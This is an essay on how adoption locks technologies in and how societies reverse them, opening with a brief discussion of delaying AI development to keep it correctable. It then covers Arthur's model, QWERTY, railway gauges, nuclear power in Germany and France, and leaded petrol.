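*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. It does not try to show that such AI will arrive. The argument may persuade readers who already expect very high stakes, but other readers can't judge from it how much to give up to keep a technology correctable.

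A delay can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how productive their work would have to be. In Gan's scenario, a regulator makes two promises about AI development. She promises to cap the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control, and she promises that no stage will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot catch up.

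Without safety research, the final AI system in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, she cannot keep both promises under any rule.

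Gan also constructs a schedule that fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. The company does nothing but safety research for a year and then resumes development. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can develop at the original pace with an eighth of its capacity and use the rest for safety. At that minimum productivity, the schedule leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

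The scenario's main inputs, including the 75 per cent, come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan warns that the resulting numbers are not estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so a regulator cannot yet say how much protection a year's delay would provide.

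## How adoption makes a technology hard to change

A technology usually becomes harder to withdraw as more people adopt it, even if the technology stays the same. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur built a small model of how this happens. He published its best-known version in 1989.

### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, and each needs one of the two. They can't wait, and they keep whatever they choose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each newcomer picks the technology with the higher payoff:

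payoff = own preference + (gain per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

Suppose each newcomer values her favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. The first newcomer picks her favourite. Later ones do the same while the numbers of adopters stay close, but once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, even newcomers who favour the other choose it.

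| A's lead over B | Advantage of A to someone who prefers A | Advantage of A to someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 98 |

When A leads by 20, people who prefer B are indifferent between the two. At 21 they choose A, as does everyone else, so from then on A's lead can only grow. Arthur calls this an absorbing barrier, and there is another where B leads by 21.

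Between the barriers, each arrival raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability. The lead is certain to reach one barrier eventually, and A and B are equally likely to win. If indifferent newcomers stay with their favourite, this takes 441 adopters (21 × 21) on average. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a formal restatement, indifferent newcomers choose at random, which would reduce the average to about 414. If A locked in with the 441st adopter, it would have 231 users and B would have 210, so an observer could easily think the contest was still open.

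Early luck strongly affects which technology wins. If A leads by *x* adopters, its chance of winning is (21 + *x*)/42. A lead of ten therefore gives A a 74 per cent chance, even though half of all future arrivals still prefer B. Arthur calls the accidents that decide the order of arrival "historical small events". Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one.

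Once A is locked in, persuading anyone to choose B becomes steadily more expensive as A's lead grows. Someone who prefers B needs a payment of 1 to choose it when A leads by 30, and a payment of 98 when A leads by 1,000. To reopen the contest at that point by paying every newcomer to choose B, an authority would have to make 980 payments averaging about 51, or roughly 50,000 in all. Arthur adds that subsidies are a poor way to keep two such technologies in balance, as a government might want to do with road and rail, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one can drive out the technology that was ahead.

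The model does not apply to every technology. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so a technology like this becomes less attractive to new adopters as it spreads, and its rivals survive. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from extra adopters eventually level off.

### Six reasons why change becomes expensive

The model uses one number for everything a technology gains from earlier adopters. In practice, these gains come from several processes, which raise different parts of what Collingridge counted as the cost of a mistake.

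A network effect exists when people find a technology more useful because others use it. The telephone is the usual example. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, describes a less obvious one in farming. Some farmers control pests partly with predatory insects. Chemical spray drifting from the next farm kills those insects, so a farmer often cannot give up chemicals unless the neighbours do too. Network effects raise the control cost, because anyone who switches alone loses the benefits of using the same technology as everyone else. They also lengthen the response time, because someone has to get the neighbours to agree. In some places, new pests or pests that resisted the chemicals upset the established method.

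Learning by doing means that makers and users improve a technology through experience with it. In Arthur's example, petrol cars gained a small lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur cites engineering studies from the 1970s which suggest that a properly developed steam car might have been as good as a petrol car or better. Nobody can be sure, because steam didn't get the same decades of development. Economists have made a similar argument about the dominant nuclear reactor design.

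Learning raises the control cost, since someone has to pay to develop the alternative before it can replace the established technology. It can also raise the error cost by delaying discovery of the mistake, because people who compare a mature technology with a crude prototype will naturally conclude that they chose well.

Sunk capital is money an owner has already spent and cannot get back. Suppose our town's heating plant costs £30 million a year to run. A better plant would cost £20 million a year, plus £15 million a year to pay for its construction. If money is all that matters, the town should keep the old plant, because its construction cost is gone either way. If the old plant turns out to be harmful, the town can scrap it early, which raises the control cost, or wait for it to wear out, which raises the error cost.

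Puffert calls this the most trivial kind of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment. Old machinery is not always evidence of path dependence. Jovanovic and MacDonald's *Competitive Diffusion* explains differences between firms by the time and money it takes to learn about better methods, so a firm with outdated machines may not have caught up yet.

When pieces of equipment have to work together, a design choice can last long after the original machines have worn out. The railway engineer George Stephenson had worked on a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that gauge for his steam railways. None of the equipment from those early railways is still in use, but more than half of the world's railways have the same gauge, even though most engineers would have preferred a wider one. Puffert explains that railways almost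 never replace all their track and trains at once, so whatever they replace has to fit what they keep.

The control cost is high here because many things have to change together, and the response time is long because those things have different owners. Spain's railway gauge differs from France's. Spain estimated that conversion would cost about $5 billion and left its railways as they were.

Skills disappear when people stop practising them. A hospital that has kept its records on computers for twenty years may have nobody left who can run a ward on paper, and organisations that hand work to AI services may lose skills in the same way. Losing skills mainly lengthens the response time, because training an experienced nurse takes longer than replacing a machine. The skills people already have also affect which alternatives they pursue. The speculative essay *The Non-Optimality of Scientific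 Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that expertise and infrastructure built around chemical rockets kept other kinds of propulsion marginal for decades. It does not separate the effect of skills from that of money already spent, which would be hard to do.

Finally, a technology creates groups with a political interest in keeping it. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, and the law required the railways either to haul them at fixed rates or to pay their owners substantial compensation. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and it would have had to compensate the owners. The small wagons disappeared only after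 the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

The compensation was a control cost, and inaction lengthened the response time by decades. Interest groups can also raise the cost of monitoring by disputing evidence of harm.

Several scholars have described how these processes reinforce one another. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power networks, used the term "technological momentum" for the way a large system gathers equipment, trained staff, firms and regulators that all keep it developing in the same direction. Gregory Unruh called the same pattern in fossil fuels "carbon lock-in". Power companies, carmakers, road builders and government departments developed together, and each made decisions that suited the others.

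The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets are. People can't adopt a better law one at a time, as they can a better product, because a legislature has to pass it. Politicians also have little reason to accept immediate losses for benefits that arrive after the next election. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, adds that organisations depend on shared expectations and on established codes and channels for passing information, which last much as durable machinery does. A regulator set up to supervise one technology may therefore be slow to adapt to its replacement.

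### Whether markets choose the wrong technology

This doesn't mean that people chose badly. In the example with two groups of adopters, neither technology is better overall, because half the population prefers A and half prefers B. Arthur used a different example to show that increasing returns can also produce a bad outcome.

This time everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 0.1 with each further adopter. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 0.3 each time. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next person, so nobody ever chooses B. Yet B would have been the better choice for a large population. A hundred people would receive a total of 1,495 if they all chose A and 1,885 if they all chose B.

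Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that anyone who owned B would have a reason to prevent this. The owner could pay the first twenty adopters to choose B, starting with 6 for the first person and reducing the payment each time, for a total of 63. From then on B would be at least as good as A, and the owner could recover the money by charging later adopters, who would get far more from B than from A.

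Their reply depends on two conditions that Arthur left out of his model. Someone must own the better technology, and someone must know that it will be better. The second condition is hard to meet when a technology is new, but waiting for that knowledge can make the change more expensive, as in Collingridge's dilemma. If nobody realises how good B could be until A has a hundred adopters, starting B takes 54 payments totalling about 435, nearly seven times as much.

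Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who starts parting his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative and is expensive to change, but nobody could have known it was worse at the time. In the third, people choose or keep a worse technology even though they know of a better one and could feasibly get it.

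They think only the third degree is a market failure. If switching would cost more than it gained, staying put is efficient, however much people regret the original decision. They count the trouble of getting everyone to agree as part of that cost. They consider third-degree cases very unlikely, because a known improvement is an opportunity for profit.

Puffert thinks this misses much of what is interesting about path dependence, since its proponents were mostly describing cases in which foresight was poor. He suggests that the coal wagons may be a third-degree case, because a better system was available and a change of ownership soon led to its adoption. But he acknowledges that nobody has worked out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law earlier.

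The contest between video recorders is a poor example of a market choosing badly. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS went on sale there in 1977. In Arthur's first model, a lead like that could easily have decided the contest. Yet VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to VHS's larger cassette, which could record for longer at the same picture quality. The first VHS machines sold in America could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, while Betamax could record for two.

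Network effects mattered later. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues showing that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and that rental shops then stocked more films for it, until Sony gave up on Betamax. Increasing returns therefore helped VHS win, even though Betamax had started first.

### The case of QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of lock-in. In 1873 the inventor Christopher Sholes found that the type bars of his typewriter jammed when the keys were in alphabetical order. He rearranged the keys so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. Typewriter makers soon abandoned the mechanism that jammed but kept the layout.

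In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to explain how adoption makes a technology hard to change. Typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. In the 1930s August Dvorak introduced a layout designed for speed, and David accepted reports that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. He concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

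Liebowitz and Margolis attacked the evidence for Dvorak's superiority in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). As Puffert summarises their case, the experiments that David relied on were dubious, and ergonomic studies gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2 to 6 per cent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated the advantage at about 10 per cent. Even so, a small gain will rarely justify the time spent retraining. Suppose a typist spends 500 hours a year at the keyboard and needs 100 hours to learn the new layout. If she then types 4 per cent more efficiently, she saves 20 hours a year and needs five years to recover the time she spent learning.

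The choice is different for a child who has not yet learned to type. Time magazine once reported that pupils at the University of Chicago's elementary school learned twice as fast on Dvorak keyboards, though the claim came from their teachers and not from a controlled trial. According to the same article, most typewriter manufacturers offered the Dvorak layout, but customers had bought only 1,000 such machines. With so few in use, a pupil who learned on one would have had trouble finding an office that used it.

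Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained, but he does not think the critics have refuted David's history. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any did so when QWERTY became dominant. They also suggested that manufacturers adopted QWERTY because it worked best, which is plausible, but so is the explanation that more typists knew it. The argument has continued for four decades. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) still describes the beliefs that the keyboard is inferior and locked in as misconceptions that David's article helped to spread.

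The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested lock-in in the laboratory, where they could decide which of two competing platforms was worse and how much of a head start it got. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their result that in sixty rounds of competition, participants never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had started well ahead. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace", as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

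That conclusion was too strong. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result. They then raised some of the payoffs for combinations of choices that were not stable outcomes. This did not change which platform was better or which was safer to choose, but participants moved to the better one less reliably. People can therefore leave an inferior platform under some conditions, but fairly small changes in those conditions may stop them. The experiments also mainly tested whether people could coordinate, since participants did not have to abandon years of training or scrap machines to switch.

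### Moving everyone at once

Arthur introduces lock-in with an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most of them drive on the left, a modest payment won't persuade anyone to switch to the right. They will switch only if they all do so together.

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which made it harder to see when overtaking. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch anyway, and traffic across the country moved to the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967.

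The network effect is no longer an obstacle when all users switch together. In the first numerical example, someone who prefers B loses 98 by choosing it when A is 1,000 users ahead, but only because the other users stay with A. If they all switch together, they keep the benefits of the network and face only the cost of conversion.

Sweden's switch to driving on the right cost around 600 million kronor. Workers had to move or replace road signs and rebuild junctions all over the country. Buses needed doors on the other side, and several cities scrapped their trams instead of converting them. The authorities also ran a large publicity campaign. Accidents fell at first, probably because drivers were being careful, and then returned to roughly their earlier level within a few years. The switch took place four years after parliament voted for it.

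Sweden had several advantages that most reformers lack. The government could make driving on the left illegal overnight. It knew that driving on the right worked, because the neighbouring countries did it, and the cars were already suited to it. No industry depended on left-hand traffic for its profits. If the British government had set a date for replacing the coal wagons, it would still have had to deal with the colliery owners.

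Companies can sometimes coordinate a change without a government. North American railways had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, but they soon settled on one once demand for long-distance transport grew. Puffert credits the formation of large companies that crossed regional boundaries, and cooperation between independent railways. Australia, where each gauge had spread over a large region before the benefits of a single one became clear, made substantial progress towards a common gauge only about a century later.

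The evidence that adoption makes change expensive is much stronger than the evidence that markets settle on inferior technologies. Even critics of lock-in rely on the first claim when they defend QWERTY by arguing that retraining would cost more than it is worth. The keyboard is a doubtful example of a market settling on an inferior technology, and the video recorder is a bad one. The coal wagons are a better example, but the law did much to keep the old technology in use. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, though they conceded that less is known about lock-in outside them.

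The mistakes that concerned Collingridge are what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis do not regard such decisions as inefficient, given what people knew at the time, but people still have to bear the consequences. Collingridge's argument rests on those consequences, so he does not need to show that the decisions were inefficient.

Their confidence in the market also depends on someone being able to profit from the better technology. This works reasonably well when the people who choose a technology also suffer from its faults, as typists and owners of video recorders do, but less well when the harm falls on others. A driver whose exhaust pollutes the air for a whole city has little reason to pay more for a cleaner engine, so a manufacturer cannot count on winning customers by offering one.

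## Nuclear power: hard to redirect and hard to leave

In the 1950s engineers knew several ways to build a nuclear power station, but by the 1970s most buyers were choosing the same kind. Germany later decided to give up nuclear power. Switching designs and abandoning reactors are both corrections, but they face different obstacles.

### How light water got ahead

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Most designs need a coolant to carry the heat away and a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. The main competing designs used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas coolant.

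*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the United States Navy. The navy wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine, and its engineers under Hyman Rickover developed one cooled by pressurised water and another cooled by liquid sodium. The water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* had trouble with leaks, and the navy soon replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

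In 1953 the government cancelled a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier and had Rickover's team adapt the design for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. That December President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Bergen argues that the resulting urgency pushed industry towards the design it could have ready soonest. A 1954 law allowed private companies to build and run reactors, and Shippingport opened in 1957.

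Public money supported nuclear power throughout. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war, and around 40 per cent of the Commission's research budget went to power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much a company would have to pay after an accident. The department estimates, with great uncertainty, that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as all the Commission's research on civilian reactors between 1954 and 1972. Although the law did not favour light-water reactors, they were the design American firms were ready to sell.

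From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete light-water stations at fixed prices. The two companies lost heavily on these contracts but gained orders and experience. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better technology to subsidize early adopters in this way, but here the firms that were already ahead did so.

### Whether a better reactor lost

Cowan writes that engineers consider light water inferior to other designs, which did have known advantages. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so a country does not need an enrichment plant, and operators can refuel many of them without shutting down. Gas-cooled graphite reactors heat up slowly if cooling fails. The rivals were not all late either, since Britain's gas-cooled station at Calder Hall began supplying the grid in 1956, a year before the light-water plant at Shippingport.

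But heavy water is expensive, and gas-cooled reactors are bulky for the power they produce. Germany also tried several alternatives and gave them up. GRS's *The shutdown of the last NPPs in Germany*, a history by the country's main nuclear safety organisation, lists heavy-water, pebble-bed, pressure-tube, superheated-steam and sodium-cooled reactors. One of them, the THTR-300, ran commercially for only about two years. The sodium-cooled breeder at Kalkar was completed in 1985, after a 12-year project, but never operated. GRS reports that technical and safety problems played a significant part in some of the decisions to give up these designs.

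This is some evidence against the claim that the better design lost, but the American design had a head start in development, as petrol cars had over steam. An example with invented figures shows how much a head start can matter. Suppose the first light-water station costs $1,000 million, and the cost falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. The thirty-second costs $590 million. A rival design's cost falls at the same rate and would be 20 per cent lower with equal experience. Its first station still costs $800 million, and the cost does not fall below $590 million until the eighth. Someone would have to spend about $540 million more on the first seven than on seven light-water stations at $590 million each. A utility that needed one station would buy a light-water one, and nobody would find out that the rival was better.

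The cost of American reactors rose as safety rules became stricter, so historians cannot use a simple learning curve to estimate what rival designs would have cost. Cowan's history is therefore much stronger evidence for lock-in than for the claim that light water was inferior. It shows that an early military choice gave light water an advantage that later buyers had little reason to undo, as in Arthur's model.

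### India, France and the United States

To explain why reactors are hard to abandon, Bergen starts by treating a technology as a combination of machines, institutions (such as agencies and licensing rules), and shared ideas about what the technology is for. When these fit together, people who act on one tend to strengthen the others, which Bergen calls a circuit of reproduction. When they conflict, there is an opportunity for change, but opponents can use it only if they have information and some power over decisions.

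The physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a three-stage plan for India's nuclear programme in 1954, and it still guides the programme. Heavy-water reactors would produce plutonium to fuel fast breeder reactors, which would prepare the way for reactors running on India's large thorium reserves. The plan suited a newly independent country that wanted to make its own energy. One department ran both civil and military research and reported directly to the prime minister, and secrecy kept safety problems from becoming political ones. Bergen considers the programme largely irreversible.

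France changed its reactor design but kept nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission wanted gas-graphite reactors, which were French and produced plutonium for weapons. The state electricity company, EDF, argued in the 1960s that the country would gain more from the cheapest possible electricity. By the end of the decade EDF had won, and France adopted the American pressurised-water design. Bergen calls this a partial reversal. EDF could do this because it was part of the nuclear establishment and helped to build the reactors, whereas the public had little information and parliament had little control.

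Later attempts to reduce France's dependence on reactors largely failed. A 2015 law aimed to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75 to 50 per cent by 2025, but in 2017 the government called this target unrealistic and a danger to supply, as Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021) reports. Parliament postponed the target to 2035 and abolished it in 2023. Only the two reactors at Fessenheim closed, in 2020. A new reactor at Flamanville joined the grid in December 2024, about twelve years late. In February 2026 the government adopted an energy plan that provides for six more reactors, with an option for another eight.

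The American programme was easier to interrupt because it depended on private companies making money. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and it withheld a 1964 revision of its accident study partly because the higher risk estimates would have hurt sales. In the 1970s environmental groups challenged the commission in court. Congress split the commission's functions between two agencies in 1974, safety rules tightened, and costs rose. New orders had nearly stopped by the end of the decade, when the accident at Three Mile Island confirmed public doubts. But most of the finished reactors kept running, and about a hundred still supplied 19 per cent of American electricity when Bergen wrote.

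India then got only about 4 per cent of its electricity from reactors and could have replaced that power, but its programme was hard to stop because of who controlled it. In France, the need to replace nuclear electricity was a serious obstacle to stopping.

Bergen's cases cover mainly the years up to 1980, and he identified the decisive conflicts knowing how each story ended, so the cases illustrate his explanation but don't test it. He left out Germany partly because a disaster abroad had triggered its exit, and partly because he thought Germany had not really developed its own reactors. He suspected that home-grown technology is harder to give up. Germany fits that idea less well than he supposed because, according to GRS's history, German designs replaced American ones in the early 1970s, and German firms exported reactors to Argentina, Brazil, Switzerland, Spain and the Netherlands.

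### Germany closes its reactors

German opposition to nuclear power began long before the Fukushima disaster. In 1975, 28,000 people occupied a building site at Wyhl and stopped construction of a power station there. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 strengthened the movement, and no new commercial station opened in Germany after 1989.

A government of Social Democrats and Greens took office in Germany in 1998. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, an industry account, the reactors then had unlimited licences with strong legal guarantees, and the Greens threatened to curtail the licences without compensation. In June 2000 the government and the utilities agreed on a limit instead. The resulting law banned new stations and capped the total electricity each existing one could produce, at a level equivalent to an average life of 32 years.

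| | Reactors left | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2000: agreement with the utilities | 19 | 29.5% |
| April 2002: phase-out law takes effect | 19 | |
| December 2010: new government extends operating lives | 17 | about 25% |
| August 2011: eight reactors lose permission to operate | 9 | |
| 2020: after three more closures | 6 | 11.4% |
| 2022: after three closures at the end of 2021 | 3 | 6.5% |
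| 15 April 2023: last three close | 0 | 0% |

Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by fourteen. The Fukushima accident happened three months later, and within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. An ethics commission then concluded that a complete exit was possible within a decade, and that summer more than 80 per cent of the Bundestag voted to end nuclear power by 2022.

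The quick exit increased the compensation the government had to pay. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law, but ruled that the utilities were owed compensation for electricity they had been allotted in 2002 and could no longer produce, and for investments made while relying on the extension. The government settled with them in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

### Whether leaving was a mistake

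In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that this cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year and the number of extra deaths at 1,100.

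The economists conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. At €500 billion per severe accident, the closures would be worth their cost only if the reactors would otherwise have had one about every 60 to 170 years. GRS reports that no event at a German station reached even level 3 on the international seven-level scale. That record cannot rule out a rare disaster, but accident risk alone looks like a weak reason for closing reactors while coal plants were available to replace them.

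The government had another reason for the phase-out. BASE, Germany's nuclear waste office, argues in *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* that people would agree on a burial site only once they knew that reactors would stop adding to the waste. BASE also points out that the war in Ukraine has exposed nuclear stations to military attack. The economists' figures do not show how much these benefits are worth, and cover the closures that followed Fukushima, not those of 2023.

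Polls in the years after 2011 consistently found a majority for leaving nuclear power, but by April 2023 two-thirds of Germans opposed closing the last reactors, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *End of nuclear era in Germany* (2023). By then the decision was difficult to reverse. Because of the energy crisis, the government had kept three reactors running three and a half months past their planned closing date, but it did not allow them new fuel. A decision to leave can also become entrenched. Politicians reversed the 2002 phase-out with a single amendment while the stations were still working. After closure, a reversal would also require fuel, licences and trained staff, and eventually new reactors.

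### What remains after the last reactor closes

Operators expect to spend up to 15 years dismantling Neckarwestheim II, one of Germany's last three reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Tributes paid as Germany's last nuclear plants close* (2023). The waste will last far longer, between 5,000 and 200,000 years according to Bergen, depending on how a country processes its spent fuel. German planners want a repository that can isolate it for a million years.

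German law sets 2031 as the target for choosing a waste storage site, but the federal company running the search said in 2022 that it would need until at least 2046. In 2017 the utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took over responsibility for storing the waste. If storage costs more than expected, taxpayers will pay the difference. GRS adds that Germany will need nuclear safety experts for decades to supervise dismantling and storage and to prepare for accidents in neighbouring countries, though it no longer has working power reactors to train them on.

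Early choices about spent fuel affect what waste remains. France and India reprocess their spent fuel, which reduces the volume of the most dangerous waste and the time it stays hazardous, but also separates plutonium that could be used in weapons. The United States mostly stores its spent fuel without reprocessing it. Transmutation might one day turn some long-lived waste into shorter-lived material. BASE reports that nobody has made it work on an industrial scale, and that it would probably not remove the need for a repository.

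Germany has closed its reactors, but it has not reversed nuclear power by Bergen's definition. Under that definition, no country that has used nuclear power can reverse it until it has an adequate solution for its waste.

### Whether the warning signs predicted this

Nuclear power has all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility. In 2017 the average reactor took seven years to build, and seven of the 53 under construction had already taken more than ten years. Reactors are also large. Biblis A, which Germany built in the 1970s, had a capacity of 1,300 megawatts and could supply about four cities the size of Munich when running at 90 per cent of capacity. Owners spend most of the money before they sell any electricity, and they depend on specialised plants to make fuel and handle waste.

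The signs are a good guide to how hard it was to change reactor designs, since testing each rival design took years and a great deal of money. They are less useful for predicting whether a country will give up nuclear power. France and Germany both relied on large light-water reactors, but France is building more and Germany now has none.

High capital costs discouraged American utilities from ordering reactors, but they favoured keeping a reactor once it was finished, because the money had already been spent. The large size of reactors also made Germany's exit easier to enforce, because the Bundestag had to deal with only 17 reactors and four main utilities, whereas a government that wanted to get rid of cars would face millions of owners.

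Small modular reactors, which factories would mass-produce, might reduce the problems of size and construction time. But a study for BASE concluded that they would be economic only if manufacturers made very many of them, and that wide deployment would carry significant risks. A fault in a standard design can also affect many reactors at once, which GRS says has happened in France.

### The case for commitment

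Reactors that are hard to abandon have also supplied decades of low-carbon electricity. The World Nuclear Association's *Germany* reports that German reactors generated more than 5,200 terawatt-hours over 62 years, and calculates that generating the same amount from coal would have emitted over 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The saving would be smaller, though still large, if gas or renewables had supplied some of that electricity instead of coal.

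Bergen accepts part of this argument. People can rely on a technology only if it is fairly stable, and he thinks a completely reversible nuclear programme might never get started.

The risk of forced closure can also deter investors. Suppose a station costs £10 billion and then earns £800 million a year for 40 years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those earnings are worth £13.7 billion today, so the station is worth building. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will close it without compensation, the earnings are worth only about £7.5 billion and nobody builds it. A promise of compensation would make the station worth building again, but it would also make closure more expensive for the government.

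This justifies protecting investors for long enough to recover their money, but not making a reactor hard to close for as long as it can run. Germany's 2002 law came close to that compromise by guaranteeing owners a set amount of electricity to sell, after which production was due to end. When the reactors reached that limit, a government worried about carbon emissions could still have decided to keep them running and close coal plants first.

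## Leaded petrol and CFCs: how two entrenched technologies were withdrawn

Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), both of which Thomas Midgley of General Motors helped to invent, were once used almost everywhere. CFCs are synthetic compounds that were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and expand foam, and they destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nearly all countries have stopped selling both leaded petrol and CFCs.

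### The first warnings about lead

In 1921 Midgley's team found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", in which some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes ahead of the flame. Engines could then compress their fuel harder and get more power from it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and by the 1970s almost all petrol was leaded, according to Chemistry World.

The first warning came in October 1924, when lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey killed five workers and put dozens in hospital. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol, suspended sales the next spring while a federal committee investigated. The committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and saw no good grounds for a ban. It asked the government to keep studying the health risk as leaded petrol spread, but the government left the research to industry.

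Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the harm from leaded petrol would develop very gradually. By the time the government noticed, he thought, nearly everyone would be using it, and many cars would run on nothing else. Collingridge described the same dilemma 55 years later. Rob De Jong of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has called leaded petrol "a huge mistake from the start", though one that people may not have recognised at the time. Henderson did recognise it. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but they had no measurement of how much harm small doses did.

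For the next forty years most of the measurements came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory in Cincinnati depended on industry money. His case for leaded petrol had four steps:

1. Everyone has some lead in the body, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic.
2. The body excretes lead about as fast as it takes it in.
3. Workers show symptoms only above about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.
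4. Ordinary people are far below that level, so petrol does them no harm.

The villagers were a poor comparison because they ate from lead-glazed pottery. The threshold came from adult workers with obvious symptoms, so it could not show whether smaller doses affected children. But few other scientists had the money or equipment to check. Collingridge called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". Genus and Stirling note that Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

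### Patterson and Needleman

The geochemist Clair Patterson had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, and he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because outside lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels of lead for natural ones, and that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that recent snow in Greenland contained about 200 times as much lead as ice from 800 BC.

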